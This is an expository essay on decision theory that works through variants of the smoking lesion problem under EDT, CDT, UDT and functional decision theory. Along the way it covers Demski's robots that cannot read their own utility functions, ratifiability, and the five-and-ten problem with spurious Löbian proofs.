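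I think the critics are right that no advice could raise the average winnings of Omega's creatures. Their objection also applies to some versions of the smoking lesion problem. If every carrier smokes and no non-carrier does, whatever they have read about decision theory, advising Susan is as pointless as advising the orphans. If 80 percent of carriers and 20 percent of non-carriers smoke, advice can have some effect, but people who take it will no longer fit the statistics.

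### Finding oneself in a world model

Nesov's talk of inhabiting a world assumes that an agent can tell which possible worlds contain it. Bensinger's wiki entry *Naturalized Induction* describes the general problem as designing a workable method of reasoning for an agent that treats itself as fully embedded in the world it reasons about. Oesterheld (2017), in an essay also called *Naturalized induction*, argued that EDT and CDT both depend on a solution. To use its observations, an agent has to rule out worlds where no agent like it makes those observations, so it has to recognise itself in a description of atoms.

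His example is One Button Per World. There are two possible worlds, each containing one agent in a room with a button. The agents are similar and want the same things. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of utility in world 1 and destroys 50 in world 2. You know the agent in world 1 is you. If the agent in world 2 also counts as you, you might be in either world, and if they are equally likely, pressing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5. If the agent in world 2 is someone else, world 2 is not the actual world, and pressing has an expected utility of 1.

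The same thing can happen to Susan. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, the person in her place has the lesion and runs L, and in the other, that person has no lesion and runs N. If only L counts as Susan, she is certain to have the lesion, so smoking scores −80, abstaining scores −90, and she smokes. Now suppose N is similar enough to count as Susan too, and she expects L to output "smoke" and N to output "abstain". She then concludes that she has the lesion if her algorithm outputs "smoke" and doesn't have it if her algorithm outputs "abstain". Smoking still scores −80, but abstaining now scores −10, so she abstains. The two calculations differ only in which programs count as Susan.

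Oesterheld doubted that such decisions have right answers. He suspected that no objective fact settles whether a physical process implements a given algorithm, since there seems to be no way to test it. He also did not think that a process implements an algorithm just because their outputs match. Merge sort and insertion sort, two methods of putting a list in order, always return the same result but go through quite different steps.

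He therefore considered a version of EDT in which the agent doesn't need to find itself in the world. This version adds a fictional copy of the agent, which he called a logical zombie, to every world model, and the agent reasons as if it were certainly this copy. The agent then affects the world only through correlations between the copy's output and what happens there. In Susan's two worlds, a copy of L would compare smoking and abstaining without ruling either world out. If L goes with the lesion whatever L outputs, the choice matters only in the first world, where smoking adds 10. Smoking scores −45 and abstaining scores −50, so she smokes.

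A drawback of this approach is that in One Button Per World the agent never presses the button, even if world 2 obviously contains nothing that runs its algorithm, because it never updates on its own existence. Oesterheld found this counterintuitive, and he couldn't say what the theory recommends in Coin Flip Creation. Dai replied that the original UDT already dealt with the problem in this way. Without conclusive evidence that the evidential version of UDT wasn't good enough, he still preferred it for its simplicity. Oesterheld agreed that the two theories seem to reason alike about medical cases.

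### Is the question malformed?

Here too, one can object that it makes no sense to ask what a mathematically specified theory would do if it had the lesion. Someone with a disposition to smoke that isn't part of UDT is running a different algorithm. People who do run UDT all make the same choice, so the lesion can't affect which of them smoke. *No, EDT did not get it right all along* takes this view of a relative of UDT in Coin Flip Creation, where an agent whom Omega has modified to take one box no longer runs the theory.

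The objection is correct about a program that we have fully specified, but it doesn't settle Susan's problem, because people are often unsure how their own minds work. A person can decide to work and then waste the afternoon, so she may reasonably wonder whether the decision theory she accepts actually determines what she does. Susan can therefore sensibly ask what she should do if she may not be running UDT, even if it makes no sense to ask what UDT would do if it had the lesion.

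Suppose Susan is 99 percent confident that she runs UDT and that UDT outputs "smoke". She gives the remaining 1 percent to running an algorithm that the lesion influences at the usual rates, with 80 percent of carriers and 20 percent of non-carriers smoking. Among 100,000 people in her position, half of them carriers, the 99,000 who run UDT all smoke. Of the other 1,000, half smoke and half abstain, and 100 of the 500 abstainers have the lesion. Her probability of having the lesion is therefore about 0.50 if she conditions on "my algorithm outputs smoke" and 0.2 if she conditions on "my algorithm outputs abstain". This gap of 0.3 makes abstaining the better choice by her calculation. Her 99 percent confidence that she runs UDT doesn't prevent this, because anyone who abstains must belong to the other 1 percent.

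She could instead condition on "UDT outputs smoke", which names a program without using the word "my". The 1,000 people who run something else then behave the same way whether UDT outputs "smoke" or "abstain", and half the population has the lesion in both cases. The average score is −40.05 if UDT outputs "smoke" and −49.95 if it outputs "abstain", so smoking scores 9.9 points higher. This restores Christiano's result for someone who is nearly sure which program she runs. It is much less useful to someone who couldn't name any program she is even 10 percent confident of running, and Dai's question about how people should decide was about people like that.

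## When the agent does not know its own utility function

An agent can be ignorant of itself in a narrower way, by not knowing what it wants. In 2017 the decision theory researcher Abram Demski built a version of the smoking lesion problem around this kind of ignorance, in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. (To steelman an argument is to rebuild it in its strongest form.)

Demski had set the original smoking lesion problem aside as ill-posed. He thought the best remaining argument against EDT was XOR Blackmail, in which a predictor sends the agent a truthful letter asking for money and an EDT agent who has read it may pay. But the same agent would commit to not paying if she could do so before any letter came, so choosing a policy in advance removes the difficulty. He wanted to know whether an agent needs causal reasoning in any remaining case.

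He found it plausible that EDT and CDT would agree if an agent could condition on every input to her decision. Real agents often can't, and he thought CDT might then correct EDT by cutting the links that the missing information would have screened off.

### Robots that cannot inspect their desires

Demski's story has equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because they would have to buy something to smoke. Both kinds value their own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this but have never seen the list, so a robot can't work out which kind it is from its own serial number.

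| | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Each robot's epistemic module holds its beliefs about the world, including causal beliefs if it is a CDT robot. Its decision module combines those beliefs with the utility function to score each act. The epistemic module has no access to the utility function, the source code or the workings of the decision module. A smoke-lover therefore acts on a liking for smoking that it doesn't know it has. It feels no craving that would reveal this liking, so the tickle defence is unavailable, and it can learn about its desires only from its actions.

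Schwarz says in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that an agent can maximise expected utility without knowing her own utilities. If he is right, the design is coherent. Demski admitted that it was a bad design and said he had no example without a bad design. But he thought it was a realistic extrapolation of the AI systems of the time and a fair model of one way in which people are ignorant of their own values.

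### What EDT robots do

Demski's EDT robots explore, which means that with a small probability ε they smoke whatever the scores are. This ensures that some robots smoke, so that probabilities conditional on smoking exist. For a smoke-lover, the two scores differ as follows:

EDT score of smoking − EDT score of abstaining = 10 − 100 × [P(smoke-lover | smoke) − P(smoke-lover | abstain)]

A smoke-lover is indifferent when the bracketed gap is 0.1. For the other robots, the 10 becomes −1, so they choose to smoke only if the gap is below −0.01, which would make smoking good news.

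The robots' beliefs match how robots actually behave, so their behaviour determines the gap, which in turn determines their behaviour. If both kinds smoke only when exploring, smoking is no evidence of being on the list. Smoke-lovers then score smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so they start to smoke. If all the smoke-lovers smoke and the others don't, smoking is almost certain proof of being on the list. Smoke-lovers then score smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, so they stop.

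The stable rate lies in between. With a million robots of each kind and ε = 0.001, about 1,000 of the other robots smoke. If 1,500 smoke-lovers smoke, then 60 percent of smokers are smoke-lovers, as are almost exactly half of abstainers. A smoke-lover then scores smoking at 10 − 60 = −50 and abstaining at about −50. So smoke-lovers smoke at only 1.5 times the exploration rate. Smoking would look worse than abstaining if they smoked a little more, and better if they smoked a little less. Demski supposes that slight noise in the robots' calculations keeps them near this balance.

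One reader worked out the general case in the comments. Let n be the share of smoke-lovers, and suppose they smoke k times as often as the exploration rate. When ε is tiny, nearly all robots abstain, so P(smoke-lover | abstain) is close to n. Indifference then requires:

kn / (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

This works only if n is below 0.9, since the right-hand side of the first equation would otherwise reach 1. If n is above 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke with a substantial probability p, nearly every smoker is a smoke-lover, and the gap depends on the abstainers:

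1 − (1 − p)n / (1 − pn) = 0.1

p = 10 − 9/n

The reader ran a short simulation, which agreed with both formulas.

| Share of smoke-lovers | How often smoke-lovers smoke |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 times the exploration rate |
| 50% | 1.5 times the exploration rate |
| 80% | 2.25 times the exploration rate |
| 95% | 53% of the time |
| 99% | 91% of the time |

With equal numbers of each kind of robot, a CDT smoke-lover scores smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. Other CDT robots score smoking at −51 and abstaining at −50, so they don't. The hunter destroys the smoke-lovers whether they follow CDT or EDT, but CDT smoke-lovers end with −90 and EDT smoke-lovers with about −100.

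Critics attributed this mistake to EDT in the original problem. The complaint about impossible statistics does not apply here, because the EDT robots produce the correlation themselves by smoking just often enough to make smoking slightly bad news.

Another commenter tried to get a similar result without such a strange design. An agent can attempt a mission worth 100 points if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, with even odds. She can first give up 10 points to run a computation that will move the probability of success to 1 percent or 99 percent. Computing first is worth 0.5 × (99 − 10) − 10 = 34.5, while trying blind is worth −450. The commenter argued that an EDT agent who usually computes would treat her attempt as evidence that the computation had gone well. She would then value trying blind at 99 − 10 = 89 and skip the computation. Demski answered that EDT conditions on everything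 the agent knows, including that she has not yet run the computation. The commenter conceded that the example had confused acting with computing, and kept it only as an indication of how badly designed an agent must be before the two theories lead to different choices.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Demski claimed that "updateless" reasoning would not help the robots, but he used the word for only one part of Dai's proposal. Demski's updateless EDT is an EDT agent that chooses a policy as soon as it comes into existence. This leaves out Dai's "mathematical intuition" M and the source code that *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives the agent.

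Choosing a policy does change what EDT recommends in some problems. In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski discusses Transparent Newcomb, in which both boxes are transparent and a predictor fills the large one for agents who would leave the small one behind even if they saw the large one empty. An EDT agent who sees an empty large box takes the small box, since it holds the only money available. If she had chosen a policy beforehand, she would have chosen to leave the small box, because agents with that policy find the large box full. Choosing beforehand helps because she has not yet updated on seeing the large box empty.

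The robots have no such update to undo. The problem comes from the utility function, which already influences the robot's choice of policy. Adopting a policy of smoking is evidence that the robot is a smoke-lover, just as smoking was. A smoke-lover therefore scores the policy at 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | it chose to smoke), so the equations and the equilibrium stay the same. If the robot chose from a still earlier standpoint, it would have no utility function to rank policies by.

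A commenter suggested getting around this by making the policy a program that consults the robot's utility function when it runs, even though the robot choosing the program can't see that function. Both kinds of robot might then replace themselves with CDT programs of this sort. Demski replied that the robots that dislike smoking would not. Such a robot thinks there is an even chance that it is a smoke-lover, in which case the new program would smoke, a loss of 1 by the robot's present values. Its expected loss is therefore one half, so it would rather write a dislike of smoking directly into the program. But choosing which preference to write in is itself evidence of which kind of robot it is, so the original difficulty returns. The commenter agreed.

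The robots don't meet the first premise of Christiano's argument, that the agent knows her code, including her utility function. If they did, the problem would disappear. A smoke-lover that could read its utility function would be certain of destruction whether or not it smoked, so it would score smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100. Any other robot would be certain of survival and would score smoking at −1 and abstaining at 0. The Steelman therefore shows that UDT needs more than choosing policies by EDT, but it is not a counterexample to UDT as Dai designed it.

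According to *Coherent Care*, Daniel Herrmann holds that UDT applies EDT's standard to policies instead of acts, so the two theories answer different questions. Demski rejects this reconciliation because he thinks of an agent as many decisions with a common purpose, and he thinks good advice should not set those decisions against each other. That reason has little to do with the robots, which make only one decision. Their case raises a different problem for Herrmann's description, because if it were complete, UDT would make the same mistake as the EDT robots.

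### Reversing the payoffs

The robot example seemed to clearly favor CDT until Treutlein changed the payoffs in a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. In his version, no robot cares whether it survives. Smoking makes smoke-lovers happy but later makes them very ill, so a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 if the hunter is about to destroy it and at −90 if it will live. The other robots value smoking at −100 in either case. All robots value abstaining at 0.

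The hunter will destroy every smoke-lover whether or not it smokes, so every smoke-lover would gain 10 by smoking. A CDT smoke-lover doesn't know which type of robot it is. If the two types are equally common, it scores smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains. An EDT smoke-lover can reason that the other type would never choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover. It therefore scores smoking at about 10 and smokes.

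With exploring robots, though, EDT's success depends on how often the other smoke-lovers already smoke. If both kinds of robot smoke only when exploring, half of the smokers are smoke-lovers, and smoking scores −40 under EDT too, so no smoke-lover has a reason to start. Smoke-lovers have a reason to smoke only once they make up more than 90 percent of smokers.

Treutlein traced the problem in both versions to the robot's calculation, which gives some probability to not being a smoke-lover but values that possibility using a smoke-lover's utilities. An agent that was really unsure of its values would evaluate each possibility using the utility function it has in that case. With Demski's original payoffs, both kinds of robot then do the same calculation, so a robot's choice is no evidence of which kind it is. Smoking scores 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5, against −50 for abstaining, so all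 the robots smoke, including those that lose a point by smoking.

A different commenter defended CDT by recasting the reversed problem as a story about a kingdom of good and evil people who don't know which they are. A magic sword leads a good person to heroic deeds, worth 10 to her, and gives an evil person a lifelong itch. If half the people are evil, a good person's CDT score for taking the sword is again −40. The commenter thought it was plainly sensible to leave the sword alone. A human might infer that she was good from a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it, but the problem rules out such introspection.

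The story makes CDT's caution look reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer Treutlein. If everyone knows that evil people never choose the sword, deciding to take it is evidence of being good, and an agent can use that evidence without a warm feeling. Good people who use it gain 10 each, while those who follow CDT get nothing. But this works only where good people can already count on one another to take the sword.

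Demski called Treutlein's case an excellent example. He wanted a rule that would use the information in an act without treating the act as a way of changing one's type, and he tentatively proposed comparing acts by their "gain":

Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(other act))

E(U | a) is expected utility given the news that the agent does a. The second term keeps that news but switches the agent to the other act, with "do" marking a change that does not affect the causes of the act. In the original problem, a smoke-lover's gain is 10 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so the smoke-lover smokes. Demski believed that the rule also gave the right answer with the payoffs reversed, and calculated gains of 10 for smoking and 0 for abstaining. Treutlein recalculated the gain for abstaining as 90 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | abstain). With equal numbers of each kind of agent, this probability is at most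 about 0.5, so the gain is at least about 40 and the rule recommends abstaining. Demski accepted the correction.

### Knowing what one is about to do

Treutlein's example and some other considerations had almost persuaded Demski to give up on CDT, but when he set out his arguments in a sequel later in 2017, he ended up much closer to it than he expected. The sequel describes a football fan who always forgets which team he supports, but who almost always picks the right team's mug on impulse. Suppose that there are four teams, that the right mug is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, and that his impulse is right 95 percent of the time. Under EDT, buying the mug he reaches for has an expected value of 9. CDT ignores the evidence his impulse gives about which team he supports, so each mug has an expected value of −5 and he buys nothing. Demski concluded that EDT mistakes evidence for influence, and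 that CDT avoids this mistake but also discards the evidence.

His new rule was that an agent should choose an act only if, given that she has chosen it, no other act would have better effects. In the original problem, smoking adds 10 whatever a smoke-lover learns from its choice, so only smoking passes. With the payoffs reversed, both acts can pass. A smoke-lover that has chosen to smoke knows it will be destroyed, so it is content to smoke. One that has chosen to abstain still thinks it might survive, so smoking looks too risky.

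| Rule | Smoke-lover, original payoffs | Smoke-lover, reversed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Nearly always abstains | Smokes, if other smoke-lovers do |
| CDT | Smokes | Abstains |
| Gain | Smokes | Abstains |
| The rule in the sequel | Smokes | Either |

In a second sequel, Demski recognised the rule as Jeffrey's ratifiability. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for individual choice, and like other equilibrium concepts it can allow several answers or none. Demski found no good way to choose among several. Picking the one with the highest expected utility fails for a smoke-lover that hates being one, which lowers its utility by 1,000. With the reversed payoffs, smoking makes the agent certain that it is a smoke-lover and has an expected utility of about −990. Abstaining leaves it only half sure and has an expected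 utility of about −500, so the agent abstains even though this doesn't change whether it is a smoke-lover.

Sometimes no single act passes. For example, if an opponent wins by guessing which side of a coin you will show, and is good at guessing, you will want to switch from whichever side you settle on. Demski therefore let the agent choose a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each act and then chooses an act at random using those probabilities.

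He reached a more general result by considering mixed strategies. It assumes that the agent gives every act at least a small probability, that she knows which mixed strategy she will choose, and that only this strategy and chance influence her act. Since she already knows her strategy, learning which act chance has produced tells her nothing more about what led her to choose that strategy. EDT and CDT therefore assign the same scores, and the same strategies are stable under both. This argument is a version of the tickle defence in which the agent knows her strategy rather than her desires.

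Suppose a smoke-loving robot knows that it will smoke unless exploration makes it abstain. It can infer that it is a smoke-lover, and neither act changes that conclusion, so EDT scores smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100. If it expected to abstain, smoking would still score 10 more, so it would switch to smoking. EDT therefore recommends smoking, as CDT does, even though the epistemic module still can't read the utility function. The original robots went wrong because they didn't know what they were about to do, and an agent can know that without seeing all of its own code.

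The drawback is that the agent will nearly always take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee her strategy but not the random draw that settles her act. If she knows that she will take one box 99 percent of the time, she is confident that the million is there, but taking both boxes would add $1,000, so she abandons that strategy. If she knows that she will nearly always take both, she expects the opaque box to be empty and has no reason to change. Only the second strategy is stable, even under EDT. She can still take one box under EDT if the predictor also foresees the random draw, but then the theorem's assumptions fail.

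A UDT agent takes one box because she is still uncertain of her output, whereas an agent who satisfies Demski's condition already knows her strategy. His result therefore justifies smoking in the way that Eells did, but it also justifies taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Demski accepted this and proposed to handle Newcomb's problem by other means, such as updateless reasoning.

He was also uneasy about the assumption that only chance intervenes between strategy and act, which he said requires an absurd degree of trust in one's randomiser. The assumption would fail if a lesion acted between the two, as in van Fraassen's version. In the later *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he attributed the result to his use of causal diagrams to represent decision problems. He now preferred to represent them as environments that an agent without memory meets one observation at a time, and in this representation UDT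 also agrees with CDT and EDT. He also gave up the assumption that one can work out counterfactuals first and add updatelessness afterwards.

In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues that agents that can't introspect should still learn about their own behaviour over time, and that this is enough for the tickle defence. The smoking robots would learn slowly at first. With equal numbers of each kind and an exploration rate of 1 percent, a smoke-lover that kept to the equilibrium rate would smoke about 15 times in 1,000 opportunities, and any other robot about 10 times. But the equilibrium shifts as the evidence builds up. Among robots whose records make them 95 percent likely to be smoke-lovers, the smoke-lovers would smoke about half the time. After one more cigarette, a robot in this group would be almost certain that it was a smoke-lover.

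## What it means to suppose an output the algorithm may not give

Even a robot that has learned from its own record that it will smoke must compare smoking with abstaining. If a deterministic program A returns "smoke", then "A outputs abstain" is mathematically false, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159, yet UDT must still score it. So far Susan has avoided this problem by not knowing which of the two suppositions is false. She still needs a way to work out what would follow from each, and some natural ways of doing so fail badly.

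### The five-and-ten problem

The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the world program, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It decides like this:

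```
search for a proof of "if A outputs 5, the payoff is x,
                       and if A outputs 10, the payoff is y"
if the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, output 5
otherwise, output 10
```

If an agent searches for long enough, the search succeeds and the agent always takes the $5, even though $10 is more.

The reason is Löb's theorem, the result in mathematical logic that a proof system can prove P if it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Let P be the statement "if A outputs 5, the payoff is 5, and if A outputs 10, the payoff is 0".

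1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, or finds some other proof that favours the $5, and outputs 5.
2. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent has not output 10. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true too.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The proof system can establish this itself, because steps 1 to 3 concern a program whose text it has.
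5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no error. The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking it would pay nothing. That conclusion is true only because the agent turns down the $10, so more thinking doesn't help.

The same thing can happen to Susan. Suppose a world program returns her expected utility, which is −40 if A outputs "smoke" and −50 if A outputs "abstain", and she smokes unless she can prove a pair of scores that favours abstaining. Let P be "if A outputs abstain, the score is −50, and if A outputs smoke, the score is −90". She would score −90 if she smoked and was certain to get cancer. If P is provable, she abstains and scores −50, so the first half of P is true, and the second half is true because she doesn't smoke. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.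 Susan therefore proves that she scores −90 if she smokes, and she abstains.

This looks like EDT's mistake, but it doesn't involve news. EDT's score of −64 for smoking came from the population statistics. The −90 isn't based on anything in the story, and a similar proof would exist even if nobody had the lesion. An agent could therefore avoid managing the news and still abstain for an absurd reason.

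The obvious repairs don't solve the problem in general. Susan could search for a proof of any pair of scores, starting with the shortest proofs, and act on the first one she finds. This works for a world program of a few lines, where the genuine proof is very short. But according to Demski and Garrabrant, spurious proofs get hardly any longer as the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the shortest proof is spurious. Adding a little doubt doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95 percent.

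People don't seem to have this trouble. In the discussion of a 2018 LessWrong post, *Decision Theory*, Demski suggested that someone who knows she will take the $10 may well have absurd beliefs about taking the $5, such as that she would have to be blind. These beliefs do no harm, because she takes the $10 anyway. Likewise, if Susan is going to smoke, her absurd beliefs about abstaining hardly matter. Absurd beliefs become a problem when they are about the better option.

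### Proof search with safeguards

Soares and Fallenstein describe proof-based UDT, a version of UDT that searches in a safer order. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the available policies and looks for a proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard system, that adopting the policy leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof.

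Susan's list has two outcomes, −40 and −50. Suppose the search tries abstaining first. A proof of "if A outputs abstain, the score is −40" would be spurious, since abstaining really scores −50, and together with the genuine proof it would show that A does not abstain. But an agent who found it would abstain, and Peano Arithmetic could prove that too. Peano Arithmetic would then prove a contradiction, so if it is consistent, there is no such proof. The search goes on to smoking, finds the genuine proof that smoking scores −40, and stops. A spurious proof that smoking scores −90 can't affect Susan's choice now, because the search stops before it reaches a score that low.

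Soares and Fallenstein credit the general result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. When the algorithm reasons about its own output, it picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. It has no such guarantee when it reasons about another program. Suppose the lesion has given someone a program that returns "smoke" whatever its input, and we use proof-based UDT to decide what that program should return. UDT can prove that the program never abstains, so it can prove that abstaining would lead to any outcome at all, and it may recommend abstaining. Soares and Fallenstein take cases like this as a reason to doubt that logical implication is the right way to interpret "what would happen if".

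Another safeguard is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take one action takes a different one. The agent then can't prove in advance what it will do, so it can't use such a proof to derive a spurious one. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant pointed out that the rule assumes a system that draws every consequence of what it has proved. A system that misses some consequences might fail to prove "I take the $5" but still prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which would bring the problem back.

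Proof-based UDT also requires knowing whether a proof exists, which no real computer can always determine, and it handles chance badly. The world program above avoids chance by returning an expected utility, calculated with the lesion's probability fixed at 0.5. Whoever wrote it had already decided that Susan's output is no evidence about the lesion. If a sorter had run A before handing out the programs, the world program would contain that run, and the proofs would take account of it. But such a program can't represent a merely statistical link between the lesion and the output. So Susan can use proof search to work out what follows from her output only once the links are settled, and she has to learn which links there are some other way.

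### Conditioning on an output

Dai and Christiano would have Susan condition on an output while she is still uncertain of it, which avoids step 3 of the argument above. If she gives each output a probability of 0.5, the logician's statement "if A outputs smoke, the score is −90" has a probability of at least 0.5, because it is true whenever A abstains. But P(score is −90 | A outputs smoke) can be zero, since it depends only on the cases where A outputs "smoke". If she becomes 99.9 percent sure that A outputs "abstain", the probability of the logician's statement rises to at least 0.999, but the conditional probability need not change.

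This protection disappears if she becomes certain of A's output. Soares and Fallenstein warned that a UDT agent who conditions on a false output faces the same difficulty EDT has with acts of probability zero. *Embedded Agency* points out that real reasoners, though not logically omniscient, can still work out what they are going to do. Conditioning can also mislead Susan before she is certain. If she is nearly sure that A outputs "abstain", most of the remaining probability of "smoke" may come from the possibility that she has misread her own code, and a lesion that tampers with code could have caused the misreading.

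An agent can keep its conditional probabilities realistic by exploring, as Demski's robots did, so that it sometimes takes each option. Demski and Garrabrant think this often works if the agent can't predict when it will explore. But acting at random can have different results from acting on purpose. In their example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer might not hold a single random theft against her, but wouldn't hire her if she had a settled willingness to steal.

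If Susan smoked because of random exploration, her smoking would not be evidence that she has the lesion. Suppose a random device makes 10 in every 1,000 carriers and 10 in every 1,000 non-carriers smoke. If carriers and non-carriers are equally common, half of these smokers have the lesion, so an agent who learned about smoking only from them would reach CDT's scores of −40 and −50. Garrabrant made the general point when a commenter proposed giving the agent a vanishingly small chance of exploring. If the agent has private random bits, and we promise that they change nothing else in the world, then exploring with them is already an intervention, and we have in effect given the agent a causal counterfactual.

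### Cutting the links into the output

Timeless decision theory makes the intervention explicit. Yudkowsky summarised it in an August 2009 LessWrong post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, replying to a question from Dai. He imagined two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Someone who knows the exact initial state of each but has not done the multiplication should expect 56,088 on Venus after seeing it on Mars. An ordinary causal diagram can't represent this, because in it the two displays are independent once the initial states are known. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. A decision is also the unknown result of a known computation, so it gets a node too.

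The agent then conditions on the known starting state of her own computation, which should screen off whatever influenced the way she decides. Last, she sets the output node to each possible value by "surgery". Sjölander describes the usual procedure, which deletes the equation that determines a variable and replaces the variable with a constant in all the other equations. Only things downstream of the variable can change. If the constant is the value the variable would have had anyway, nothing changes. So if A in fact outputs "smoke", supposing "smoke" describes the actual world, and only scoring abstention requires supposing something impossible.

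For an ordinary act like smoking, this supposition describes something possible, since someone could take Susan's cigarettes away, but nobody can make a program return something other than what it returns.

In Susan's case, conditioning on the starting state has the same effect as Christiano's argument. After she reads her code, her probability for the lesion becomes q. If she learns from the code everything about the lesion that could bear on her output, the surgery has no remaining link to the lesion to cut, and conditioning on the output would also leave q unchanged. Yudkowsky also meant the surgery to allow the formula to be evaluated for a supposed output without first working out the actual output, because having to do that would lead to an infinite regress.

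Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed the idea further. On their account, two systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on it, even if neither affects the other. Functional decision theory (FDT) holds fixed everything that does not depend on the agent's decision function and chooses the output a that maximises

E(V | do(A outputs a))

where V is utility. UDT by conditioning uses the same formula without the "do". The main theories therefore differ in two separate respects.

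| | Condition | Intervene |
|---|---|---|
| On the act | EDT | CDT |
| On the algorithm's output | UDT as Christiano explained it | Timeless and functional decision theory |

Yudkowsky and Soares mention a conditioning version of FDT in a footnote but set it aside because nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical statements. Their own version can handle an agent who is sure of her output. Their imaginary FDT agent, Fiona, is almost certain that she takes one box in Newcomb's problem and that the million is there. When she considers taking both boxes, she imagines her decision function returning "two boxes" and the predictor having foreseen it, so the million is probably not there.

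### What functional decision theory says about the lesion

In Yudkowsky and Soares's smoking lesion problem, 99 percent of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, against 1 percent of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000, so EDT favours abstaining once P(lesion | smoke) exceeds P(lesion | abstain) by more than about 0.001.

The first argument doesn't depend on the theory it supports. A CDT agent would eagerly accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the predictor made its prediction, because accepting would make the million much more likely. She would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, even if it were offered before the cancer developed, because it would do nothing for her health. So Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ even by CDT's standards, although a CDT agent takes both boxes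 if nobody offers her the commitment in time.

Their formal treatment assumes that the lesion works by changing the agent's utility function. With the lesion, smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and without it, −$1. There are thus two decision functions that Fiona might be running, and she can't tell by introspection which one is hers. Let p be the probability that she has the lesion, and r the probability that the non-carrier's function outputs "smoke". (The correct value of r is 0, but it makes no difference.) If the carrier's function outputs "smoke", the score is

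p × (10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000r)

and if it outputs "abstain", the score is

p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000r)

The difference is $1,000 × p, so a carrier smokes. If p is 0.5 and r is 0, the scores are 500,500 and 500,000.

Smoking adds only 1,000 × p because the carrier's function controls Fiona's act only if she is a carrier. The surgery also contributes little here, because the lesion determines which function she runs but doesn't affect what either function returns. If she conditioned on "the carrier's function outputs smoke" instead, p would stay the same unless she had a special reason to link that output to having the lesion. She would then smoke because her supposition is about a named function instead of "my act". In fact, carriers who follow FDT smoke and non-carriers don't, so anyone watching Fiona light a cigarette could infer that she has the lesion.

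Something similar happens with the robots that can't inspect their desires. With Treutlein's reversed payoffs (10 for a smoke-lover about to be destroyed, −90 for one that will live), smoke-lovers following CDT abstained, but under Fiona's method they smoke. If the smoke-lover's function outputs "smoke", there is an even chance that the robot is a smoke-lover and gains 10. Otherwise the other function is in control, and the robot abstains and gets 0. Smoking therefore scores 5 and abstaining scores 0, however few of the others already smoke. With Demski's original payoffs, smoking scores −45 and abstaining scores −50, so smoke-lovers smoke there too.

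Something still has to pick out the right function. Fiona's formula names its node after the model it is using, so a carrier's calculation is automatically about the carrier's function, even though Fiona has no belief about which function that is. Demski's robots were similar, since their decision modules used a utility function that their epistemic modules had no access to. This ignorance is odd, because a robot that noticed which function it was reasoning about would know its type. Yudkowsky and Soares had a related objection to the problem. They agreed with Eells that it is contrived to have agents choose without knowing their own desires, and added that a population of EDT agents would not produce the statistics. They called the problem "badly confused", said they had included it only for its historical importance, and recommended that philosophers abandon it.

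### The algorithm or the cut

Susan's problem can still show which of the two changes, moving to the algorithm or cutting its incoming links, lets her smoke. In the table, "code unknown" means that Susan knows only the population statistics. "Code known" means that she has also read her code and knows what it indicates about the lesion, but has not yet worked out its output.

| | EDT | CDT | Condition on the output | Intervene on the output |
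|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lesion, code unknown | Abstain | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Ordinary lesion, code known | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| A reliable predictor implants the lesion | Abstain | Smoke | Abstain | Abstain |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Two boxes | One box | One box |

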